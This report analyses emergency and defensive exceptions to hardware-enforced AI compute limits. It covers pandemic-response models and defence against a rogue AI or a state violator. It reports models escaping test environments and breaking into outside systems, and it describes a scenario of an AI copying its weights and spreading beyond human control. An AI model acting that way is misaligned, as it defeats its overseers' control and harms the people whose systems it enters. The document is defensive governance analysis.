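# Emergency and defensive exceptions to automatically enforced compute limits

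## Compute limits enforced by hardware, and what an exception to them is

A compute limit caps the computation that a developer may use to train an AI system, or that a group of chips may perform. Several proposals for international agreements on AI contain one. Most rely on people to enforce it, with inspectors visiting data centres, auditors checking what companies declare, and governments responding to violations. Some would build the limit into the chip or its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, so that the hardware blocks a forbidden computation without a human decision. No state has agreed to an automatically enforced limit of this kind, and the chips it would need do not yet exist even as a working prototype. The evidence on how such a limit would work in a crisis therefore consists of proposals, calculations and the record of comparable regimes, such as arms control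 treaties.

A limit that no state can lift alone is hard to break, but it could also stop a government that urgently needs a large training run, e.g., to respond to a pandemic or to defend against a rogue AI (one that acts outside human control and against human interests). An exception would let that government proceed. However, a state with no emergency might also claim the exception, and the limit would lose much of its value to everyone else.

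### Training, inference and FLOP

An AI system such as a chatbot is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights automatically. Chips repeatedly run examples through the network, compute how far its output is from the desired output, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. Inference is the use of the finished network, e.g., to answer a question. Developers can also train a finished network further for a particular purpose, which is called post-training.

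The size of a training run is measured by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in floating-point form, a computer's version of scientific notation. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that an agreement could set its threshold in either unit. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. If each chip sustains half that speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take one chip about 63 years, 1,000 chips about 23 days, and 10,000 chips a little over two days.

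AI progress also depends on data and algorithms, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons for limiting compute. It is detectable, because large training runs need buildings full of equipment and a great deal of power. It is excludable, because governments can restrict access to advanced chips. And it is quantifiable, because FLOP are a measurable, if rough, proxy for a model's capabilities. A concentrated supply chain also makes compute easier to limit. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and that ASML makes all of the most advanced lithography machines used to produce them.

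However, a fixed compute limit allows more capable models as algorithms improve. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), better algorithms have historically cut the operations needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. After four years at that pace, a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that now takes about 8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the parties left the limit unchanged, fewer projects, legitimate or dangerous, would need an exception over time. If they lowered it to keep pace, it would cover more and more owners of modest clusters.

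### A yardstick: 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP

Existing law uses compute thresholds to trigger duties and does not forbid training above them. The EU AI Act places extra obligations on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Ansari observes that both rely on figures that developers supply. Treaty proposals are stricter and vary widely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of these proposals, lists thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP.

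The proposal by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in the United States is a useful reference point because it includes a full treaty text. The MIRI draft envisages a coalition led by the United States and China. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires the coalition's authorities to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs need neither approval nor monitoring. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models whose weights anyone could download in 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the ban would prevent developers from training comparable models. Existing models would stay in use, since the draft mainly restricts training and does not restrict inference on them.

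Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep a concentration of chips larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and about four years to reach 10^24. An owner of unmonitored chips could therefore exceed the monitoring threshold fairly easily, but could not practically reach the banned amount.

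### Verification and automatic enforcement

Under an agreement that relies on verification, a forbidden run remains physically possible, but the parties arrange to detect it. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only three include firmware licensing, under which a chip works only while it holds a valid licence. Ansari describes related designs, in which a chip carries an allowance that shrinks with every authorised computation, or halts once it reaches a preset total of FLOP. The MIRI draft starts with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips. Its coalition would later develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, since finer control would permit more safe uses with fewer inspections.

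Human enforcement could start much sooner. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests, for example, that American companies devote at least 70% of their compute to inference for outside customers and 25% to published safety research, with auditors inside the companies checking the percentages. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues believe the US government could impose a slowdown today with essentially no further preparation.

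Scher and colleagues concede that their verification methods are designed to detect secret violations and do not prevent open ones, to which the coalition would have to respond with diplomacy, sanctions and, in the end, disruption of the project. A government with 10,000 suitable chips could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in two days, before a council had met. Chips designed to block such a run would prevent this.

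Limits enforced by hardware would also prevent an honest government from exceeding them in an emergency. An inspector who finds an oversized run can ask what it is for. The other parties can then accept the answer, protest or retaliate, so a state in a real emergency can act first, explain afterwards and face a penalty if nobody believes it. A counter in a chip only counts operations, so it can't distinguish a model for designing vaccines from one for designing weapons, which may need the same number. Any judgement the parties want to apply must therefore be written beforehand into the ruleset (the machine-readable rules that the chip enforces), or into the procedure for changing the ruleset, which in some designs requires cryptographic signatures from several states.

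Automatic enforcement also makes mistakes more harmful. A simple cap on total FLOP would not work, because a data centre of 10,000 chips serving ordinary customers would pass 10^24 FLOP every few days through inference alone. The mechanism therefore has to distinguish training from inference. Ansari reports that software classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model in cooperative cloud environments, but that nobody has systematically tested them against users who disguise their work. An error rate of one in twenty is tolerable if an error leads to a question from an inspector, but much less so if it halts a computation during an emergency.

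Human discretion also has drawbacks. Officials can yield to pressure or ignore an ally's violations, and rivals who expect this will trust the agreement less. This is a large part of the case for enforcing the rule in hardware.

### Four kinds of exception

A *standing carve-out* is a permanent permission for a named kind of use. The MIRI draft encourages carve-outs for safe, application-specific AI, such as self-driving cars.

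An *emergency waiver* is temporary permission granted because of a particular event. After an outbreak of an unknown virus, for instance, the parties might allow one laboratory a single run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP within the next 60 days.

A *defensive exception* allows a party to exceed the limit to counter an attack, a rogue AI or another party's violation. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of rogue AI agents could be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). Permission to train a larger model that could find and remove such a swarm would be a defensive exception.

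A *withdrawal right* lets a party leave the agreement altogether, usually after a notice period. A state might announce that it will leave in six months and then train whatever it likes.

In an ordinary treaty, each of these is a legal permission that a state can act on at once. Under automatic enforcement, a state can have the permission without the ability to use it. A waiver has no effect until the chips accept a changed ruleset, and a government's data centres may still be restricted after it lawfully leaves the treaty. Negotiators would therefore have to settle each exception in both the text and the hardware. A mismatch could make a right worthless or allow something the text doesn't permit.

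The main abuse to guard against is the false claim, in which a party uses an exception without a real emergency. That party gains a head start, the advantage of exceeding the limit before others do. Some false claims would be easier to expose than others. Foreign laboratories can confirm an outbreak, but evidence of a rival's secret training run probably comes from intelligence services that will not share it. Under a carve-out for self-driving cars, parties are likely to dispute whether a given model is really for driving. A party can withdraw without making a false claim if the treaty doesn't require a reason, and the notice period gives the others time to react. With waivers, a laboratory still has the model after the permission expires. If it trained a more capable model for a pandemic, it can go on using that model for other things unless the parties also control inference.

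### How far the hardware has come

Ansari rated 20 hardware-level mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Cloud providers' billing records and coarse power monitoring are deployable now. On-chip FLOP metering, which a hardware compute limit depends on, is rated "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) reached a similar conclusion a year earlier in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They gave hardware-enabled mechanisms their lowest grade for readiness, and their highest to defining compute thresholds and to monitoring or restriction at data centres.

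The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but its makers designed them for debugging, and anyone with access to the firmware interfaces can reach them. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for a limit and the weakest against a determined opponent. One alternative is to spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip. They would take up less than 1% of its area, but each block would be physically exposed. Another is to put a single supervising processor in a sealed enclosure, which is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. No published work has settled how much this would slow the chip down.

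Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the new chips, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of them to be in use. If work began at the end of 2026, that point would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. There is time to design exceptions before anyone needs them, although no such limit would be in place during an emergency in the next few years.

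Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to be tamper-evident, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, because absolute protection against a state is unrealistic. If so, a desperate government could still override the limits even without an exception, provided it was willing to let other states see that it had done so. The limits also would not apply to chips outside the system, such as a hidden cluster of older chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. Hundreds of thousands to millions of the rest have no known owner. States that had limited their own hardware would have good reason to ask for a defensive exception against whoever controlled a hidden cluster.

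### The politics of 2026

Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist. The mood has since shifted, but towards looser measures. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Shortly before, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the means of slowing AI development, because the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They did not yet ask any company to slow down.

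On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for an immediate slowdown. Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Amodei ranked a ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, as the easiest agreement for governments to reach, joint testing of models before release as harder, and a "speed limit" on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves as harder still. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists competition, the pursuit of profit and resistance from President Trump among the obstacles. Anthropic's head of public policy urged Washington to block sales of the most advanced chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with any plan for both countries to rely on chips with a common ruleset.

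Two more proposals followed on 30 November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. They favour measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Someone has to test a model to find its perplexity, so a chip that counts operations cannot enforce a perplexity limit. The proposal would presumably depend on human evaluators.

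The British Prime Minister's Office set out the government's own plan on the same day in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, none of which is a limit on compute: human control over AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI serves good ends.

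## Pandemic response: what a compute limit would and would not block

A compute limit would cause deaths in a pandemic only if the response needed a computation above the limit and waiting for permission delayed something that saves lives, such as a vaccine. COVID-19 is the best test of both conditions. Researchers had free use of many of the world's largest supercomputers, and their records show roughly how much computation they used.

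### What computing did in COVID-19

The US government and IBM launched the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium in March 2020, and governments, universities and companies lent it their machines. By its own count, it supported 114 projects and had a combined capacity of 603 petaflops, or about 6 × 10^17 FLOP per second.

*The CoViD-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium on Summit* (Messer 2021) describes the 11 projects that ran on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Most simulated how the atoms of the virus's proteins move. One used machine learning to search about 22,000 drugs for pairs that might work together against the virus, and a laboratory then began testing the five best pairs. The 11 projects received 1.42 million node-hours, a node being one of the 4,608 computers that made up most of Summit. Each node had a peak speed of 4.3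 × 10^13 FLOP per second, so together the projects used at most 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The threshold at which the MIRI draft would ban a single training run is more than four times that amount.

Epidemic models, which estimate how infections would rise or fall under a given policy, need far less compute. Suppose a model simulated each of the world's 8 billion people for a year, used 10,000 operations per person per day, and ran 1,000 scenarios. This would take about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/300 of the threshold at which the MIRI draft requires even monitoring.

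Designing Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine took two of the 342 days between the publication of the virus's genome and the vaccine's authorisation in the US. Chinese scientists published the genome on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the vaccine's sequence two days later. They could move this fast because researchers had spent years studying the spike proteins of related coronaviruses. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, the final large trial began on 27 July, and US regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Manufacturers then needed roughly another year to produce enough doses for most of the world. More computation could have saved two days at most, unless it had led to a vaccine that needed less testing or was easier to make.

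A future response may be faster. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, wants to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. A two-week wait for permission to train a model would have been 4% of Moderna's timetable but would be 14% of a 100-day one.

The Consortium's own delays were mostly administrative. According to Messer's timeline, the White House announced the Consortium on 22 March, the first proposal arrived on 24 March and the first project started on 26 March. About 50 projects were active by mid-May. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), a US government review, concluded that access to powerful computers was not enough. Agreements negotiated in advance and earlier contact with the health agencies would have saved time. Because the Consortium had no formal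 partnership agreements, it could support only open, publishable research, which excluded much of the private sector's work on treatments.

### Simulations that a chip might mistake for training

Treaty proposals limit AI training, so protein simulations would remain legal. A chip could still block one by mistake, and some simulations are large enough for this to matter. Folding@home runs simulations on volunteers' home computers. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021) estimates that Folding@home peaked at 1.01 × 10^18 FLOP per second, on about 280,000 GPUs (chips also used to train AI) and 4.8 million ordinary processor cores. At that speed it would have performed 10^24 FLOP in eleven and a half days. The simulations revealed more than 50 hidden pockets on viral proteins where a drug might bind, and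 an international project to develop a patent-free antiviral used the data.

Home computers would probably fall outside any agreement, but a government that repeated this work in a data centre would use the same chips that train AI. Whether those chips blocked the work would depend on what they measured. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests hardware that automatically shuts down clusters above a threshold, and gives 10^20 FLOP per second as an example. Folding@home reached about a hundredth of that speed. A cap on total operations would be more of a problem, particularly at the lower of the MIRI draft's two thresholds, where a training run needs approval. The Consortium's projects on Summit averaged up to 2 × 10^22 FLOP each, twice that threshold. A chip that misclassified such a project as training would stop it until an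 official intervened.

Designers could use some signals to tell scientific simulations from AI training. Simulations usually calculate with 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, while developers mostly train AI with 16-bit or 8-bit ones. Folding@home also splits its work into small pieces that run independently, whereas chips that train one large model have to exchange results constantly. But some of the COVID-19 work combined simulation with AI. One team simulated the spike protein within a viral envelope of 305 million atoms, on up to 24,576 of Summit's GPUs, and was automating the handover from simulation to AI analysis. Another trained a small neural network to sort the protein shapes that its simulations produced. These workloads include a little AI training and are probably the hardest to classify. Ansari reports a classifier with 95% accuracy. If it had been equally accurate on the Consortium's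 114 projects, it would have misjudged about six of them.

A laboratory in this position needs someone to correct the chip's mistake quickly, rather than permission to exceed the limit. The parties could reduce such mistakes by approving common simulation programs beforehand, so that chips accept their exact code.

### Which biology models the limit would forbid

The closest biological counterpart of a chatbot is a sequence model. Developers train it on DNA or proteins written as strings of letters, and it learns to predict letters that are missing or come next. Researchers use such models to estimate whether a mutation is harmful or to propose new sequences. *C3P* (2026), a study of gene regulation in bacteria, gives the usual formula for the computation:

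training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (roughly, the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens, the units of text or sequence the model processes in training. In Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute in California, each token is one letter of DNA. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) reports 40.3 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion tokens for the largest version, which gives 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP. The paper also lists training figures for several other models. The entries marked "calculated" in the table below apply the same formula to published sizes.

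| Model | Parameters | Training data | Training FLOP | Status of a new run under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, largest version | 40 billion | DNA | 2.25 × 10^24 | Forbidden |
| EDEN, largest version | 28 billion | DNA | 1.6 × 10^24 (calculated) | Forbidden |
| ESM3, largest version | 98 billion | Proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 | Forbidden |
| xTrimo | 100 billion | Proteins | 6.0 × 10^23 | Needs approval and monitoring |
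| Evo 2, middle version | 7 billion | DNA | 1.0 × 10^23 (calculated) | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Evo 1 | 7 billion | DNA | 1.26 × 10^22 | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Evo 2, smallest version | 1 billion | DNA | 6 × 10^21 (calculated) | Free |

*Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models*, from Basecamp Research, gives the size of EDEN, one of Evo 2's successors, and its 9.7 trillion tokens. The formula assumes that training used each token once. ESM3's compute is harder to count. Its developers put the total at over 10^24 FLOP, and Brixi and colleagues list 1.07 × 10^24, only 7% above the proposed ban. But the formula gives 4.5 × 10^23 for the 771 billion tokens in their list, probably because that figure counts each token once, although training went over much of the data repeatedly. A developer could therefore make a forbidden run look permitted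 by reporting the size of the dataset instead of the work done, though a counter in the chip would catch this.

All three forbidden models are general tools, and it is unclear how large a model an emergency project would need. Biohub's *ESM3* reports that the model solved harder protein-design problems as it grew from 1.4 billion to 98 billion parameters. But in *C3P*'s comparison of DNA models, a specialised model with 149 million parameters did about as well as the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 at finding genes that bacteria regulate together. According to Epoch AI, the top protein language models use about ten times more training compute than specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A new model built for one question about one virus would therefore probably take 10^23 FLOP or less to train. The MIRI draft might require its developers to wait for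 approval, but would not ban it.

### Running and adapting existing models

The MIRI draft leaves existing models in use, and running them takes little compute. *C3P* used about 8 × 10^18 FLOP to process 26 million proteins with an older and smaller ESM model, which would take one H100 a few hours. Biohub's researchers used ESM3 to find a bright fluorescent protein unlike any known in nature, after testing two batches of 96 candidates in the laboratory.

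Extra computation at this stage, which a limit on training would not restrict, can partly make up for the lack of a larger model. Brixi and colleagues used Evo 2 to design DNA with a chosen pattern of open and closed regions. The model generated many versions of each 128-letter stretch, other models scored them, and the researchers kept only the best. The designs improved steadily with more versions, and about 30 per stretch were enough for good results.

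Researchers can also fine-tune an existing model by training it a little further on data about a new pathogen. Biohub reports that the companies BioNTech and InstaDeep fine-tuned an ESM model on coronavirus spike proteins, and that the resulting model flagged 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. A coronavirus genome has about 30,000 letters. By the formula above, fine-tuning the largest Evo 2 on 33,000 such genomes, or about a billion tokens, would take about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP. That is about a fortieth of the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold, and 16 H100s could complete the training in less than a day.

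This conclusion depends on the ruleset counting only the new training. If it also counted the computation used to train the original model, every adaptation of Evo 2 would exceed the limit from its first step. Negotiators could have good reasons to count both, since otherwise a developer might split one forbidden run into several permitted ones. They would then need a separate allowance for small adaptations.

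### Approval can take longer than training

Suppose a government does need to train a large new model, somewhat bigger than Evo 2, using 3 × 10^24 FLOP. An H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers. At 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation (the share of peak speed that a run sustains), each chip delivers about 10^15 FLOP per second, and 10,000 chips deliver 10^19. The run then takes 300,000 seconds, or about three and a half days. It would take 35 days on 1,000 chips and about eight hours on 100,000.

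These figures are optimistic for an unfamiliar kind of model. Brixi and colleagues describe considerable engineering work to keep their chips busy, including new algorithms and a new architecture. According to NVIDIA, the team's cluster had 2,048 H100s. Training the largest Evo 2 model on that cluster would take about 13 days at the speed assumed here.

Even so, a 30-day approval would take almost nine times as long as the run on 10,000 chips, and adding more chips would not shorten the approval. The Consortium had its first project running four days after its launch and about two weeks after the first discussions. But its members volunteered their machines, even though this delayed other research, and no rival government could veto a project.

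Developers can do some of the preparation while the government waits for approval. Before the main run, they have to gather data and test it on smaller models. The Evo 2 team tried various mixtures and found that long-sequence training on the raw genomes of complex organisms gave poor results, because most of that DNA does not code for proteins. Many tests of this kind would fit under the limit. If preparation takes two weeks and the government applies on the first day, approval delays the model only by the time it takes beyond those two weeks. If the first run fails, the government may need permission for another.

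### The case for an exception, and two alternatives

The best argument for an exception is that a new pathogen may be unlike anything in existing models' training data. One of the Summit projects tried to predict the structures of the coronavirus's 29 proteins. Experiments had determined only 8 of these structures by April 2020. Messer reports that the project's hardest problem was a lack of usable predictions from an existing machine-learning system, which had not been trained on these proteins.

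The largest DNA models have an even wider gap. Evo 2's developers deliberately excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants, from its training data. In tests on proteins from human viruses, the model's scores did not correlate with how well the proteins worked. A government facing a new virus might therefore want a model of similar size that does cover human viruses. If it worked, such a model might identify, before they spread, mutations that would let the virus escape a vaccine.

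The number of deaths in a pandemic could justify taking a large risk. Zimmerman and colleagues cite more than 925,000 COVID-19 deaths by 12 September 2020, or roughly 3,800 a day since the first reported death in January. A rule that delayed an effective vaccine by a week at that stage could have led to thousands more deaths, even if the vaccine at first prevented only some deaths.

An outbreak supplies very little of the data needed to train a large biology model. Evo 2 was trained on 9.3 trillion genetic letters, while a new coronavirus adds 30,000, or a few billion once laboratories have sequenced 100,000 samples. Because almost all the data exists before the outbreak, the parties could train a model in advance, keep it in reserve and fine-tune it when a new virus appears. They would have to replace it every few years as methods improved, and each replacement would need permission to exceed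 the limit, but they could consider those requests without time pressure and inspect the data first. For most pandemics, this seems to me better than an emergency waiver, although it would fail if a crisis revealed a need that nobody had foreseen.

A standing exemption for biology models, similar to the MIRI draft's provision for medical AI, would remove the wait altogether. It would be hard to enforce, because counting operations cannot distinguish Evo 2, which learns to predict the next letter of DNA, from a model that learns to predict text. Inspectors would have to examine the training data to confirm that a run was biological, since a state could otherwise train a general-purpose model and claim it was a biology model.

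Even for needs that nobody foresaw, the parties could agree on a procedure in advance. The National Science and Technology Council proposed this for a US reserve of computing power. Its proposal included agreed criteria for activating and deactivating the reserve, a permanent office to review requests, and at least one exercise a year. The office could also ask for activation in a crisis that met none of the criteria. An international version might shorten approval to days if the governments involved had rehearsed it.

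A government might instead ask for a better general-purpose AI to help run its whole response. A waiver for 3 × 10^24 FLOP would do little for that, since training Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model from 2024, took 3.64 × 10^25 FLOP. A waiver large enough to improve on the best existing systems would permit the kind of training the limit is meant to prevent.

### The same models can help to make weapons

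A model that predicts which mutations help a virus to spread is useful both to vaccine designers and to anyone who wants to make a virus more dangerous. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* singles out models that predict how transmissible or drug-resistant a pathogen is. The gap in Evo 2's training data is a safety measure against the same misuse. When its developers tried to make it produce proteins of human viruses, the results were effectively random. An emergency model trained to fill that gap would lack this protection.

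A blanket exemption for biology would reverse earlier US policy, which treated biology models more strictly than others. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains that the 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The threshold for other models was a thousand times higher.

Publishing a model of human viruses would create a further problem, because nobody could recall it after the emergency ended. The Consortium supported only open research, and the proposed US reserve would expect its users to release their data and code to the public. The Evo 2 team published its model's weights, code and training data. Openness helped researchers build on each other's work during COVID-19. Developers of a human-virus model could instead keep the weights in a monitored facility and send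 only results to outside laboratories, but the work would be slower and fewer people could check it.

A compute limit gives little protection against smaller biological projects. Brixi and colleagues warn that further training for a specific task may undo their exclusion of human viruses, and the estimate above suggests that such training could stay far below the monitoring threshold. Refusing a pandemic exception would therefore block the largest new models but leave this route open. The *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, finds that AI coding agents are also making computational biology easier to enter. It describes the first serious bipartisan US bill that would require companies that make DNA to order to screen their orders for dangerous sequences. Such checks could stop a harmful design before it became physical material, whatever the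 size of the model that produced it.

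## Defence against a rogue AI or a state that breaks the limit

Governments can fight a pandemic mostly with small or existing models. Against a hostile AI system, they may want a general-purpose model more capable than their opponent's, which a compute limit forbids them to train. Whether they would need one depends on how the crisis unfolds. In the first scenario below, an AI system spreads outside human control. In the second, a party to the agreement secretly trains a forbidden model. Defenders could start a new training run, run more inference on models they already have, or shut chips down. Only a new training run would require an exception to a limit on training.

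### An AI system spreads outside human control

The crisis begins when an AI agent with access to its developer's computers copies its own weights to servers outside the developer's control. The copies spread to more machines in data centres, homes and offices, and start to disrupt services. Defenders notice the damage before they know the cause. After some days they identify the model, find many of the machines it runs on and cut them off. Other copies survive and adapt while the defenders hunt for them.

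Events in 2026 made the first step easier to imagine. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. These were accidents, and far less serious than a model that spreads and resists removal.

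The power to shut down chips would help most before a rogue AI spreads beyond data centres. Barnett and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to shut down an AI system confined to data centres, but are unsure that anyone could shut down one that had spread widely across personal computers. Chips built to enforce a compute limit might speed up a shutdown in data centres if they needed a licence that authorities could withhold. They would not help with home computers or with older chips outside the system. Barnett and colleagues also suggest slowing the spread through stricter identity checks at cloud providers, financial services and online work platforms. These checks require no training compute.

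Removing the surviving copies would take a lot of skilled work, because someone has to inspect each affected network, find the flaw that let the AI in and repair it. Existing models can do much of this, and defenders could run many copies of them. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP to produce one. If 10,000 H100s ran at a tenth of their peak speed, they would produce 5 million tokens per second, enough for 100,000 copies working at 50 tokens per second each. The table compares this with other things defenders might do. Its numbers are rough calculations for a model of this size, except for the Llama 3.1 figure.

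| Defensive task | Amount assumed | FLOP | Status under the MIRI thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 100,000 copies of an existing model for a day | 50 tokens per second each | 9 × 10^22 | Permitted, as inference |
| Fine-tune a model on records of the attacks | 10 billion tokens | 6 × 10^21 | Free |
| Train a model by trial and error in simulated networks | 100 billion tokens | 8 × 10^22 | Needs approval and monitoring |
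| Train a new model on the scale of Llama 3.1 | Meta's published figure | 3.8 × 10^25 | Forbidden |
| Train a much larger new model | Ten times the reporting threshold in the 2023 US order | 10^27 | Forbidden |

As with the biology models, the ruleset would restrict fine-tuning if it counted the computation that went into the original model. It would also interrupt inference if the chips could not detect it, since a simple cap of 10^24 total operations would halt the 100,000 copies in less than 12 days.

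Defenders would have the strongest reason to train a larger model if the rogue AI were more capable than anything they had. This is less likely while the limit holds, because the rogue AI would probably be a copy of an existing model, which the defenders could run on more chips. They might not trust their copy to fight the rogue AI, since it could share whatever goals led the rogue AI to escape, but they could use another developer's model instead. The defenders would be worse off if the rogue AI had improved itself or had come from a secret project.

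A large training run might also finish too late. At the speed assumed for the pandemic model (8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation), 100,000 H100s would need about 116 days for 10^27 FLOP, and the developers would then have to test the result. A run on the scale of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, would take about four days but would probably add little to what defenders already had. New training is therefore more useful in a conflict that lasts for months than in the first weeks of an outbreak.

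### RAND's options of last resort

Vermeer (2025) examined what the United States could do alone, at short notice and with global reach, if a rogue AI threatened human survival or the continuity of government. The RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, covers an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and specialised AI tools.

The first option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each detonation would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 of them. The effect on AI is very uncertain. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field inside to a tenth, and buildings that house large numbers of chips may be among the better shielded. But the pulse could disable the power grid,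 which might harm people's ability to respond more than it harmed the AI. To other nuclear powers, the detonations would look exactly like a preemptive strike.

Shutting down the internet would slow the AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate. But the internet has few central points of failure, and most of the largest operators are probably outside the United States. Disabling the system that translates website names into numerical addresses looks more feasible, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers are headquartered in the United States, but an AI might use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting the physical links would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 undersea cables. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet.

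The third option is to release AI tools against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other options, but calls them highly speculative. A hunter/killer AI would have to be capable enough to beat an adaptable opponent and still remain under human control, and it may be impossible to achieve both. The defenders' main advantage is hardware, because a rogue AI has to find computing power on hijacked devices, while a hunter/killer AI could be given entire data centres.

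Vermeer concludes that prevention matters most, that governments should coordinate before a crisis, and that no existing tool is reliable against a rogue AI that has already spread around the world or soon will. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, which might well stop a rogue AI that defenders caught early.

A limit on training would not prevent defenders from using an electromagnetic pulse or shutting down the internet. It could prevent them from training a better hunter/killer AI, but they would keep their advantage in hardware, since the AI would use their data centres for inference rather than training.

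### A party trains a forbidden model

In the second scenario, a state wants to train a model the agreement forbids. Inspectors make this hard in a declared data centre. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares an unapproved run to getting a plane off a runway without an air-traffic controller noticing. The state therefore plans a run of 10^26 FLOP on 10,000 H100s that it has never declared, which takes about 116 days at the same speed as before. On day 60, another party's intelligence service finds signs of the project. The state refuses the other parties' requests for an explanation and an inspection. The other parties impose sanctions and discuss stronger measures while the run continues.

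The best outcome for the other states is to stop the run, which requires no training compute. Undeclared chips would probably lack the agreed controls, so nobody could switch them off remotely. Scher and colleagues' plan provides for "Protective Actions" to disrupt such a project. Barnett and colleagues describe another plan, *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which states deter each other from such projects by threatening sabotage.

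If the others can't stop the run, they may want to match it. A coalition with 100,000 chips would need about 12 days for the same computation. Even if its members spent 30 days agreeing to start, they would finish around day 102, two weeks before the violator. A coalition with far more hardware therefore has time to wait for good evidence. It would not have that time if it discovered the project on day 110, or if a great power openly used 100,000 chips of its own and finished in 12 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their plan, as long as AI chips exist, a state that decides to flout the agreement might need little time to do so. Even if the coalition finished first, the world would end up with two forbidden models.

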